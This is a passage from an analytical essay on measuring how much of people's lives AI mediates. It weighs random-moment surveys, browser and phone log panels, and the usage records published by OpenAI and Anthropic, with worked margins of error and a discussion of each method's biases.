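margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 760) ≈ 0.015

The 7,000 answers are worth about 760 independent ones, and the estimate is 5% plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

A change from one year to the next is harder to measure because both years' figures have errors. If researchers repeated the study with 200 new people, the measured share would have to rise by about 2.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A true rise of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the true share would have to go from 5% to about 8.5%. A study of this size would most likely have missed the 1.6-point rise that the labour economists' survey found in the share of American work hours spent with generative AI over the nine months to August 2025.

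Sending more prompts to the same people would hardly help, as these alternatives show:

| People | Prompts each | Intraclass correlation | Effective answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35 | 0.24 | 760 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 70 | 0.24 | 800 | 1.5 |
| 1,400 | 5 | 0.24 | 3,570 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 35 | 0.47 | 410 | 2.1 |

Prompting 1,400 people for one day each would yield the same number of answers as prompting 200 people for a week and would halve the margin of error, but researchers would have to recruit seven times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, they would need to prompt about 2,100 people a year, 35 times each.

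The last row of the table may be the most realistic. Brody, Schwindt and colleagues, in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, and Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, both found an intraclass correlation of 0.47 in students' diaries of their AI use, which gives a design effect of about 17. The students reported minutes or rated their agreement with statements, so the correlation could be different for yes-or-no answers. A small pilot study could test this.

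Even a week of prompts provides little information about any one person. Someone who spends 5% of waking time with AI has roughly a one-in-six chance of answering no to all 35 prompts.

### A check against phone logs

Nobody seems to have checked momentary reports of AI use against logs, so the closest evidence is about social media. Verbeij and colleagues followed 159 Dutch pupils, with an average age of 14, for three weeks in June 2020. Six times a day, the pupils used a slider to report how many minutes of the previous hour they had spent on Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat. Software on their Android phones recorded how long those apps were open.

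The pupils' reports agreed poorly with their logs. The correlation between pupils was 0.44, so pupils who reported more use than their classmates tended, though loosely, to have more in their logs. Across hours for the same pupil, it was 0.30. Both figures are below 0.50, which Verbeij and colleagues treat as the minimum for acceptable convergent validity. On average, the pupils reported 14 minutes of use an hour (23% of the time), while the logs recorded 6 minutes (10%).

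Verbeij and colleagues nevertheless defend the self-reports, arguing that they predicted the pupils' feelings about as well as the logs did. The argument is convincing for closeness to friends. When pupils used social media more than usual, they felt slightly closer to their friends, with a standardised effect of 0.094 using self-reports and 0.096 using logs. The argument is weaker for well-being, where the logs showed a small positive within-pupil effect of 0.058 and the self-reports showed essentially none, a statistically significant difference. All of these effects are small, which makes it easier for two measures to look alike.

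So a psychologist who wants to know whether social media brings friends closer could reasonably use either measure. But the mediation share is a level, and here the self-reported level was more than twice the logged one. The trend could still be right if people exaggerated by the same factor every year, but a three-week study can't show whether they do. Halving reported AI use to correct for exaggeration would also be unwise. *Cyberoception* (Okoshi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people overestimated their calls and messages but underestimated their screen time.

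Two points favour the method. The logs may undercount use, since they missed social media on other devices and on websites, though they may also overcount in places, because an app can stay open while its owner talks to a friend. The pupils also had to add up minutes over an hour, whereas "what were you using when your phone buzzed?" requires no arithmetic and almost no memory, so it might well get more accurate answers. But Verbeij and colleagues also report that their hourly questions agreed with the logs no better than ordinary retrospective surveys did, which casts doubt on the idea that a shorter recall period would fix the problem.

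### Missed prompts, fatigue and reactivity

The Dutch pupils answered 63% of their prompts, although they earned €0.30 for each answer and a chance of winning €25 for answering all six in a day. Individual pupils' response rates ranged from 3% to 100%.

Missing answers reduce precision only slightly. If the 200 people in the example answered 63% of their prompts, the margin of error would rise from 1.5 to 1.6 points. But missing answers can also bias the estimate if AI use affects whether people answer. Suppose the true share is 5%, and people answer 80% of prompts that arrive while they are using AI, because the phone is already in their hand, but 62% of the others. The measured share would be 6.4%. If they instead use AI mostly when they are busy at work, and answer 40% of those prompts and 64% of the others, it would be 3.2%. Recruiting more people would not reduce this bias.

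Fatigue limits how long a study can last. *GLOSS* (2025) notes that participants often find prompts burdensome, especially when the questionnaire is long. The study with 12 prompts a day stopped after five days for this reason. Another study, described in the same work on stressors, lasted 56 days but sent only one prompt a day. A yearly series would therefore need short bursts of prompts, either with new people each year or with volunteers patient enough to come back, who may not be typical.

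Asking people about their behaviour can also change it, an effect psychologists call *reactivity*. Someone who has to report several times a day whether a chatbot made their last decision may start to feel uneasy about it. For *LLMs as Oracles*, researchers showed people a personal report on how they used AI. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and resolved to rely on it less for their judgements. However, a detailed report is a stronger nudge than a phone prompt, and resolving to rely on AI less doesn't mean they did.

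In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, paying some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the first group reported using AI significantly less than the second. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the change in use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records covered only one service and fewer people, so they could have missed a real difference. Taking part may also have changed what people said about their AI use more than it changed the use itself. Researchers who prompt people at random moments could test whether taking part affects AI use by logging participants' phones for two weeks before the first prompt and seeing whether use shifts once the prompts begin.

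### Studies of AI use so far

Few such studies exist. Among those from 2025 and 2026, the diary study by Brody and colleagues comes closest to measuring a mediation share. In April and May 2025, they texted American medical students every three days for three weeks, asking how many minutes they had studied in the past 72 hours and how many of those they had spent using AI. On average, students reported studying for 186 minutes and using AI for 36 of them, or 19%. Students in their clinical years used AI for 31% of their study time, and those in earlier years for 16%.

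These figures have a clear numerator and denominator, unlike those in most research on AI use. But recalling three days of study is very different from reporting what one is doing now, even though Brody and colleagues describe the method as capturing use in real time. Only 71 of the 1,332 invited students (5.3%) enrolled, and those most interested in AI may have been the most likely to join.

Li and colleagues had far more complete data. The 260 Chinese design students in their study filled in 97.75% of the questionnaires they received on 14 teaching days, although this figure excludes people who had dropped out or answered too rarely. The students rated statements such as "Today, I used generative AI to support my design learning tasks" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average score was 4.05, which can't be converted into a share of time or tasks.

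*Beyond Her* (2026) used repeated questionnaires over 14 days to track the moods and risky behaviour of people who use AI companions, but did not measure how much of their lives AI takes up. A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, calls for researchers to use this method to measure young people's chatbot use itself.

Zhao and colleagues probably came closest to being able to compare what people said about their AI use with what they did. They sent participants eleven daily questionnaires about mood, work and socialising, and had software that could access recent ChatGPT conversations from any device. But the questionnaires did not ask about AI. With one more question, they could have made the comparison for the half of participants who were free to use AI on all but one day.

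## The case for device and browser logs

Computational social scientists study behaviour through digital records, which they prefer to asking people what they did. Phones, browsers and websites produce such records automatically, as *log data*. Software makes each entry while the person is using the site, so neither a poor memory nor the wish to make a good impression can distort it. That wish may matter here, since *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites research suggesting that it leads some people to under-report their AI use.

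Logs from an independent panel also cover the rest of a person's browsing, so they supply a denominator for AI use and can show which activities it replaces. They also give some clues about why people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula may be a student revising for an exam, an analyst preparing a presentation or an investor weighing a purchase. Blank and colleagues argue that the sites the person visited just before and after can help distinguish these purposes.

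### How a metered panel works

A *metered panel* is a group of people who have agreed to let a company record what they do on their devices. Comscore, an American audience-measurement company, recruits households with free software and similar incentives. Each household installs an application that records the address of every web page someone visits on the computer, and the time and length of the visit. In Britain, Ipsos runs the Ipsos iris panel, which covers computers, phones and tablets. UKOM, the industry body that oversees the service, reports in *Online Market Overview Mar 2026* (2026) that Ipsos combines data from 10,000 panel members with visit counts from the websites themselves.

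The tracker records addresses, so someone has to decide which ones count as AI. Ipsos uses a list of 36 sites and apps. IAB UK, an advertising trade body, reproduces the full list in *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), a page it keeps updating. Most entries are obvious, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but the list also includes Ada, which supplies customer-service chatbots to other businesses. A person who complained to a shop's chatbot may therefore count as an AI user, just like someone who opened ChatGPT on purpose.

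Visits then have to become minutes. Comscore drops visits shorter than three seconds, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity, and removes traffic that seems to come from bots. Researchers can add up what is left:

AI share of browsing time = seconds on AI sites ÷ seconds on all sites

Researchers who use logs also have to weight their panels, as pollsters do. In 39% of the homes in Blank and colleagues' sample, the head of the household was aged 45 to 54, compared with 18% of American homes with internet access, so they weighted the homes to match the census on age and income together. As with surveys, weighting can't correct for self-selection, because people who accept a tracker in return for free software may use AI differently from those who refuse.

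### Up to 90 days of browsing history

Emily McKinley, a doctoral student at the University of California, Davis, and three colleagues asked people to export the history that Google's Chrome browser had already stored, rather than install a tracker. This is a form of *data donation*, in which people download their own records and give them to researchers. Using an existing history largely avoids reactivity, because most of it probably dates from before its owner heard of the study.

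*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers collected up to 90 days of browsing history from each of 499 students at two universities and 455 members of the public, more than 14 million website visits in total. They identified AI visits using a list of well-known services and had a language model sort the other sites by topic. AI sites made up an average of 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. Among the students, ChatGPT received over 85% of the AI visits, and a small number of people accounted for most of the AI traffic, so the average poorly describes almost everyone in the sample.

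These are shares of visits, which can differ greatly from shares of time. Suppose a student opens ten search results for 20 seconds each and then spends 20 minutes in one conversation with ChatGPT. If the conversation stays at one address and counts as one visit, AI accounts for one of the eleven visits (9%) but 86% of the time. When a chatbot replaces several short visits with one long one, counting visits will tend to understate its share of time.

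### The same homes before and after ChatGPT

Blank and colleagues did have data on durations. Comscore gave them browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, so they could follow the same homes before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

By the last quarter of 2023, someone in 9.3% of the homes had visited ChatGPT at least once. A year later the figure was 16.3%. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose faster, from 0.14% to 0.40%. The 0.40% includes homes that had never used it, so the average among homes that had tried it was about 2.5%. By the end of 2024, 24% of the homes with the youngest heads of household had tried ChatGPT, compared with 11% of those with the oldest.

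To find out how ChatGPT changed the rest of a home's browsing, the economists used an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but affects the outcome in no other way. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and visiting job sites in the same week without either causing the other. Their instrumental variable was the share of a home's browsing time in 2021 that went to sites whose functions ChatGPT could largely perform, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in homes of similar age, income and region.

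The economists estimate that ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites but barely changed time on productive sites, including ChatGPT. Search sites' share of browsing fell by 18 percentage points and news sites' share by 4, while games' share rose by 10. In the half-hours when a home used ChatGPT, 80% of its browsing time went to productive sites. The economists attribute the pattern to people finishing homework, research and errands faster and spending the time they saved on entertainment.

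The estimated size of the leisure effect is hard to believe. Homes one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew about 4% more. If ChatGPT caused all of that 4%, and only in the additional 2.5% of homes that adopted it, leisure browsing in those homes must have grown to about 4.5 times its previous level. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to more than 18 times.

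Another possible explanation is that some of the homes that spent much of 2021 on study sites had teenagers who, by 2024, had finished school and had more time for games. Blank and colleagues allowed for the general types of site each home visited, and found no sign that the homes were already diverging in the year before ChatGPT's release. Both checks help, but neither would detect the effect of a teenager leaving school in 2023.

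The direction of the changes is more credible than their size. It suggests that AI can take over a task, as in the woman's flight search, while adding little to the time people spend using AI.

### Using AI and reading about it

For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Pew Research Center bought browsing data for March 2025 from a panel of 900 American adults. Its researchers ran a script that fetched the text of each page the panel had visited, about 2.5 million visits in all, and searched it for a long list of AI-related terms. They also trained a model to separate passing mentions from pages that were mainly about AI or showed an active interest in it.

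| What people did at least once that month | Share of the panel |
|---|---|
| Visited a page that mentioned AI | 93% |
| Made a search that produced an AI summary | 58% |
| Visited a page focused on AI, or an AI tool | 49% |
| Visited the site of an AI tool | 13% |
| Searched for something about AI | 10% |

The 93% figure is almost useless for measuring mediation. Many people saw the term because Facebook's sidebar linked to its Meta AI tool, or because a shop advertised a product as "AI-powered". A newspaper article about AI that a human editor chose is not AI-mediated either. The 58% were people for whom an AI system had condensed search results, and they outnumbered visitors to AI tools by more than four to one. A researcher who counted only visits to chatbots would have missed the most common form of mediation that the study could detect.

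Pew Research Center found that visits to AI tools and AI-focused pages together made up less than 0.05% of all visits, while McKinley's team found 0.44% for AI sites alone. One possible reason is that Pew's script could not read pages that require a login, as many chatbot conversations do. The samples and dates also differ. A ninefold gap between two studies of ordinary American adults is a reason not to rely on any single figure of this kind.

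### Newer figures

These low shares are already out of date. Datos, whose panel has tens of millions of desktop users, reports that AI tools made up 1.65% of American desktop activity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.31% a year earlier, according to PPC Land. MediaPost cites that figure and another from the same report, which rose from 0.41% in January 2025 to 0.93% in March 2026. The first series grew by about a quarter, while the second more than doubled. Combining the second's starting point with the first's end point would mistakenly suggest that AI use had quadrupled.

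Britain has the best recent audience figures, because Ipsos iris includes phones. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monthly British audience grew from 4.6 million in February 2024 to 9.5 million in February 2025, or 19% of internet users. A year later, Ipsos' *How deep is the UK's generative AI divide?* (2026) put ChatGPT's reach at 33%, and at nearly six in ten among people aged 15 to 24. Ipsos counted 20.2 million users of all the AI tools on its list in July 2025, 24 million in January 2026 and 26.4 million in April 2026, about half of internet users aged 15 and over.

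Ipsos (2026) counts anyone who visited at least once during the month, so its audience figures don't measure time spent. UKOM's report for March 2026 provides enough data to estimate a rough upper limit on time spent in ChatGPT's smartphone app. The 52.6 million people online averaged 5 hours and 3 minutes a day, or about 494 billion minutes over the month. Gmail ranked tenth among smartphone apps, with 5 billion minutes, and ChatGPT was not in the top ten. ChatGPT's app therefore took up at most about 1% of British online time, or three minutes a day per person online. Its website and other AI tools would add to that. The smartphone apps of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok together took up 24%, so the British mediation share depends mostly on whether ranked feeds count as AI mediation.

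Changes in method can create artificial breaks in trends from panel data. UKOM revised its estimate of the online population in October 2025, which may have affected the apparent rise in AI users from 21.1 million in September to 22.5 million in October. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, could not compare results from the two phases of its research because the recruitment rules for its panel of children had changed.

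### What the logs miss

| Log | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome histories, described by Dolan | Websites visited in Chrome | Other browsers, phone apps |
| Comscore homes, studied by Blank and colleagues | Browsing on home computers | Phones, work computers, AI tools other than ChatGPT |
| Panel used by Pew Research Center | Web pages on registered personal devices | Apps, most work devices, text behind a login |
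| Ipsos iris, endorsed by UKOM | Websites and apps on computers, phones and tablets | AI built into other products, anything running in the background |

The largest gap in studies of home computers is phone use. In March 2026, computers accounted for only 14% of British men's online minutes and 7% of women's, so these studies cover perhaps a tenth of the time people spend online. AI use is also growing quickly on the devices they miss. In June, Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps, projected that the time people worldwide spend in generative AI apps would more than double in a year.

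Logging phone use is possible but awkward. For *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children* (2026), Culverhouse, Adair and colleagues had Android users install an app that recorded each unlock and app switch. Apple does not allow outside software that kind of access, so iPhone users sent a daily screenshot of their Screen Time summary. Of the Android users, 93.5% provided seven complete days of data in a row, compared with 61.7% of the iPhone users.

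The same researchers worked out how many days of logging are enough to describe a person's week. If *r* is the reliability of a single day's figure, then:

reliability of *k* days = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For total screen time on Android phones, *r* was 0.69, so two days of logs give a reliability of 0.82, above the usual standard of 0.80. AI use is probably much less regular from day to day. If its *r* were 0.2, it would take 16 days to reach the same standard. As with time diaries, the number of days matters more for identifying heavy users than for estimating a national average.

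Household panels also leave out work computers, where much AI use happens. Even Ipsos iris may undercount AI use at work. IAB UK reports that 44% of the time spent on AI tools in August 2025 was between 9am and 5.29pm. Those hours make up 53% of a 16-hour waking day, so people appeared to use AI less per waking hour during office hours than outside them. Summer holidays and weekends could explain some of that, but so could employers that don't let staff install a tracker.

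A list of AI services also goes out of date. It was reasonable for Blank and colleagues to track only ChatGPT up to 2024. But *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the prompts in Comscore's panel fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. A researcher who repeated the household study today and still tracked only ChatGPT would miss half of the prompts, and could mistake a switch between chatbots for a decline in AI use.

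AI inside other products is harder to list because it often has no address of its own. In Comscore's data, the share of desktop Google searches with an AI summary rose from 25.8% in July 2025 to 39.4% in June 2026, but a browser log would record all of them as visits to Google. Even when researchers can identify an AI feature, their panels may give different estimates of its use. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, which answers a search with a conversation, made up 6.8% of searches in the web-analytics company Similarweb's data in October 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that it made up 0.13% of American visits in Datos's panel for the second quarter, with use flat or falling. That is roughly 1.3% of searches, given that traditional search made up about 10% of desktop activity in an earlier Datos report covered by PPC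 Land. AI Mode may have grown fast over the summer, or the two panels may contain different people.

These browser logs don't include what people asked. A newer panel does, because its members let a company called Verso connect to their ChatGPT accounts. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026) covers 118,163 prompts from 12,321 people, collected between January and October 2026. That is fewer than ten prompts per person in ten months, so the panel almost certainly did not capture everything its members typed. It is better suited to studying what people ask than how much they ask.

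Agents are a problem for every log in the table. If the woman's agent compares flights on a distant server, her devices record only the five minutes she spent giving it instructions. If it works through her browser, the log may show 40 fare pages that she never saw. Comscore's bot filter might remove those pages, which would keep the agent's clicks out of her browsing time but also erase the evidence that an AI system had done the work. Rules for cleaning phone data can have a similar effect. Culverhouse and colleagues shortened any event longer than six hours to ten minutes, sensibly assuming that nobody had used one app for that long. That rule would remove nearly all the time recorded for an agent app left running overnight.

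### Minutes on screen and minutes of attention

Logging software measures how long a page or app was open or active, not where the person was looking. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter and then goes to make tea may add several minutes to their logged AI time while reading nothing. If a session ends only after 30 minutes without activity, a long interruption could add as much as half an hour.

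Logs can also undercount attention to AI. Ipsos iris does not time sites or apps that are in the background or "out of focus", meaning that the user has clicked on something else. If the man types in his own document while reading from the chatbot's draft beside it, the time may count as word processing. If he talks to an AI assistant while the phone is locked in his pocket, the time may not count at all, although he is paying closer attention to the conversation than he did to the letter.

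People often use more than one device at once. If someone scrolls through a ranked feed on their phone for an hour while a film plays on their tablet, the devices record two hours of use. Dividing the time on the feed by total device time gives an AI share of 50%, while dividing it by the hour that passed gives 100%. Both figures could overstate how much attention the feed received, because the person may have spent most of that hour watching the film.

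## The case for AI companies' usage records

When the woman's agent compared fares on a remote server, only the company running the agent had a full record of its work. The company behind her chatbot likewise has what she wrote about her brother and what the chatbot answered, while a browser log would show only 15 minutes on the chatbot's site. Economists at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use records like these to study AI use. OpenAI (2026) presents Signals, its programme for publishing figures from such records, as a complement to official statistics, and argues that AI adoption is moving faster than traditional economic measurement can track.

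The companies have far more data than any pollster. OpenAI classified 1 million ChatGPT messages from each of 27 months for the October 2026 edition of Signals, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). In a simple random sample of 1 million messages, a share of 32% would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for Pew's survey.

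Companies can also measure continuously. Each earlier edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, drew on a single week of conversations. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day and could follow use hour by hour. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have badly overstated how often people ask Claude about tax.

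### From a message to a published percentage

OpenAI describes its procedure in a guide to the Signals data. It has four main steps:

1. OpenAI samples messages from the personal accounts of adults. It leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data used for training, and weights the messages so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic.
2. Software strips out names and other identifying details.
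3. An LLM classifier, meaning a language model that sorts text into categories, labels each message according to written instructions. It also receives the earlier part of the conversation as context.
4. OpenAI adds up the labels, adds random noise to the totals and publishes only the resulting shares.

A classifier labels the messages, and no employee reads them. Its instructions are short and rely on examples. For instance, to help it decide whether a message is part of someone's job, they give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) generated the measures for its January report by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts.

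The noise in the last step provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single message from the published figures. Adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that OpenAI set ε to 1 for July to September 2026, which makes the factor about 2.7. To publish the share of messages in group A rather than group B, OpenAI calculates:

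published share = (A + noise) ÷ (A + noise + B + different noise)

Noise of 50 messages would hardly affect a count of 322,000 but would change a count of 200 by a quarter. Worldwide figures are therefore much more reliable than those for one topic in one small country. OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer weighted messages.

### Asking, doing and expressing

One of the classifier's labels describes what the person wanted from ChatGPT. *Asking* means seeking information or advice to become better informed or make better decisions, such as what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* means requesting work that the model will mostly produce, such as a report, a translation or some code. *Expressing* covers messages that request neither, such as a greeting or a complaint about the weather.

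The first large study to use these labels was *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. They classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. The sample contained about 1.5 million messages, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Doing was more common at work, where it made up 56% of messages in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

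Doing is a poor measure of delegation. Having ChatGPT make an email more formal counts as doing, even though the user has already decided what to tell the recipient. The woman who wanted to know whether to apologise to her brother was inviting a verdict on something that mattered a great deal to her, but her message counts as asking. Of the four degrees of mediation, asking mostly corresponds to advising, while doing could involve choosing, acting or little more than typing. A rise in doing would show that people want more finished work from ChatGPT, but it would be weak evidence of who makes their decisions.

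### The figures for September 2026

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the split between asking, doing and expressing separately for work and other messages. OpenAI's article *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that doing was more than twice as common at work as outside it, and that asking was still the largest category outside work.

Work has become a much smaller part of what people send to these accounts, as Rijo's figures from the October release show:

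| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

This shift alone could lower the overall share of doing, even if nobody's habits changed at work or elsewhere. If 56% of work messages and 27% of all others counted as doing in both months, the overall share would still fall from 42% to 36%, because work messages now make up a smaller share of the total.

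The table also doesn't show that people have stopped using AI for work, because OpenAI leaves out business accounts and all use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that leaving out Codex and its business and education products understates use at work and in education. If a programmer stops pasting code into ChatGPT and gives the whole job to Codex instead, that work drops out of the data even though the programmer is delegating more to AI. Such switches may partly explain the fall in programming, maths and data analysis from 13.5% to 4.6%.

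The October release also sorts work messages by activity, which brings it closer to measuring decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of American work messages in the first quarter of 2026. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These labels identify the kind of work a person brought to ChatGPT, so the classifier could give the same label to messages from a manager who wants three arguments against a plan and one who wants to be told whether to approve it.

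### Anthropic's autonomy scale

Anthropic tries to measure more directly how much decision-making people leave to Claude. For each conversation, a classifier rates how much freedom Claude had to make decisions on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations, calculations and simple questions score low because the task largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

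In the June report, Anthropic compared Claude Code, a coding agent that people also use for other work, with its ordinary chat service and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. That difference is about 9% of the scale's range, the same as if 37 in every 100 conversations moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. Averaging the scores also counts every step as equally large, although going from 4 to 5 might involve giving up far more control than going from 1 to 2.

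About a third of the gap arises because people use Claude Code to make different things, including more software. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, arises because people leave more to Claude when making the same kind of thing. Better models explain only some of it. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that all used the smaller Sonnet model. The product seems to influence how much people delegate. This matters for forecasts because companies can redesign a product much faster than people usually change their habits.

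### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

Blog posts are the clearest example. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session.

Suppose a man writes one post a week in chat, using 13 rounds of two minutes each, or 26 minutes in total. He then switches to Claude Code, spends five minutes on one prompt and publishes the result. His messages have fallen by 92% and his minutes by 81%, but Claude now decides the structure, examples and wording that he used to correct. A browser log would show a steep drop in his AI use. A random sample of messages, such as OpenAI's, would also be one-thirteenth as likely to include any given post, so it would give the least weight to the work he delegated most fully.

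The example assumes that the same person switches, but Anthropic compared sessions that may come from quite different people. Someone who writes a blog with a coding agent may have saved detailed instructions and a folder of notes, so one prompt contains more guidance than it seems to. Long exchanges are not always a sign of control either. Anthropic's separate measure of automation would count a conversation as automated if the user spent thirteen rounds requesting small revisions, such as making an email more casual.

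People also don't always spend less time with AI as they delegate more to it. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Each task may take less of their time, but they have Claude do many more tasks. In the June report, conversations about tasks from higher-paid occupations had longer outputs from Claude and 1.53 times as many turns as those from lower-paid occupations. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people stay involved in the most valuable work.

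Averages can also hide a change at the extremes. In The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's median stretch of work without human intervention stayed near 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, while the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. So messages and minutes can rise or fall as delegation grows, and a series built on either needs a separate count of the work people delegated.

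### What a company can't divide by

Company records lack a denominator for decisions, just as they do for time. Although 21.6% of American work messages to ChatGPT concern decisions and problems, ChatGPT could have had a part in 2% or 40% of decisions at work and the published figure would be the same.

Shares of messages also don't show how much people use the service. If everyone sent ten times as many messages in the same proportions, every figure in the table above would stay the same. Signals ranks countries by messages per person, but that ranking would not change if use doubled everywhere. Occasional totals provide some of this information. The United Nations University's summary gives more than 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 25 messages per user per week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50%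 more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. These figures show that individual use was growing, but not how much of anyone's life it covered.

A company also doesn't know what its users ask a rival's chatbot, which matters more now that ChatGPT has lost so much of its share to Gemini and Claude. Combining the companies' reports would be difficult because they measure different things. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* contrasts an OpenAI analysis with one from Google. Google measured how many of an occupation's standard tasks appeared in conversations with Gemini, and in the median occupation, 21% of those tasks met Google's threshold. OpenAI measured whether people's messages involved work from an occupation other than their own.

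TechInformed also points out that OpenAI's records don't show whether anyone used the output or had an expert check it. The woman's chatbot may have advised her to apologise, but its maker doesn't know whether she did. Anthropic has begun to link survey answers to some users' records, which could eventually help fill this gap. The people affected by a decision also may not be users. If an employer's software sends job applications to Claude for ranking, Anthropic has a record of the employer's requests, but applicants whose applications no person reads appear only as text in those requests.

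### Changing categories and products

Like pollsters, the companies change their methods between editions. OpenAI increased its monthly sample from 100,000 messages in the first version of Signals to 300,000 and then to 1 million, and recalculated the figures for earlier months. According to Rijo, the 2025 study found that 53% of messages were unrelated to work in June 2024 and over 70% were a year later. In the recalculated series, the share was 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the old figures with the new ones would suggest that personal use had fallen since mid-2025, but the revision alone could explain the difference. Southern (2026) similarly notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the rise in information-seeking is smaller than in earlier data.

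Recalculating past figures is the right way to handle a change in method, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing it. Recalculation can't correct for new products, because there is no usage data for Codex or Cowork from before they existed. The Decoder reports that by February 2026 coding was moving from Claude's chat service to its API, which lets software call the model directly, and that Claude Code made up a growing part of the API traffic. A report on chat alone would therefore show people coding less with Claude.

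Anthropic's decision to group Cowork with chat could cause a similar problem. Cowork can carry out long tasks by itself, so if more people use it, the average autonomy of the combined group will probably rise. The 0.37-point gap would then shrink, and a reader might conclude that Claude Code users had become more cautious when chat and Cowork users were delegating more.

### Companies that grade themselves

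Both companies use language models to label the conversations, and Anthropic uses the very model whose autonomy it wants to measure. Even an impartial classifier makes mistakes:

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If 40% of messages are "doing" messages, and the classifier recognises 90% of those but wrongly adds 5% of the others, the measured share is 39%. If a newer classifier wrongly adds 10% of the others, the measured share becomes 42%, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. Over a year, that three-point rise would look like a real trend. Companies can address this by running the old and new classifiers on the same messages for a while and publishing both results.

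Outsiders can't check the labels against the original messages, for good privacy reasons. They can at least examine the method, since OpenAI publishes the classifier's full instructions and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) releases the resulting data under an open licence. Researchers could run the same instructions on conversations donated by volunteers and have people label those conversations too. Anthropic expects classification to become harder, because AI systems may increasingly deal with one another in ways that simple classifiers can't capture.

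The companies also profit more from some conclusions than from others. OpenAI sells advertising to users of its free and cheapest plans, whose messages are mostly unrelated to work, and it sells subscriptions to people who want help with their jobs. OpenAI begins its August article by saying that AI is moving from something people ask to something they put to work. As evidence, it cites the finding that people ask AI to do tasks more often at work than elsewhere, which doesn't show a change over time. In OpenAI's own data, the share of messages related to work had fallen over the previous two years.

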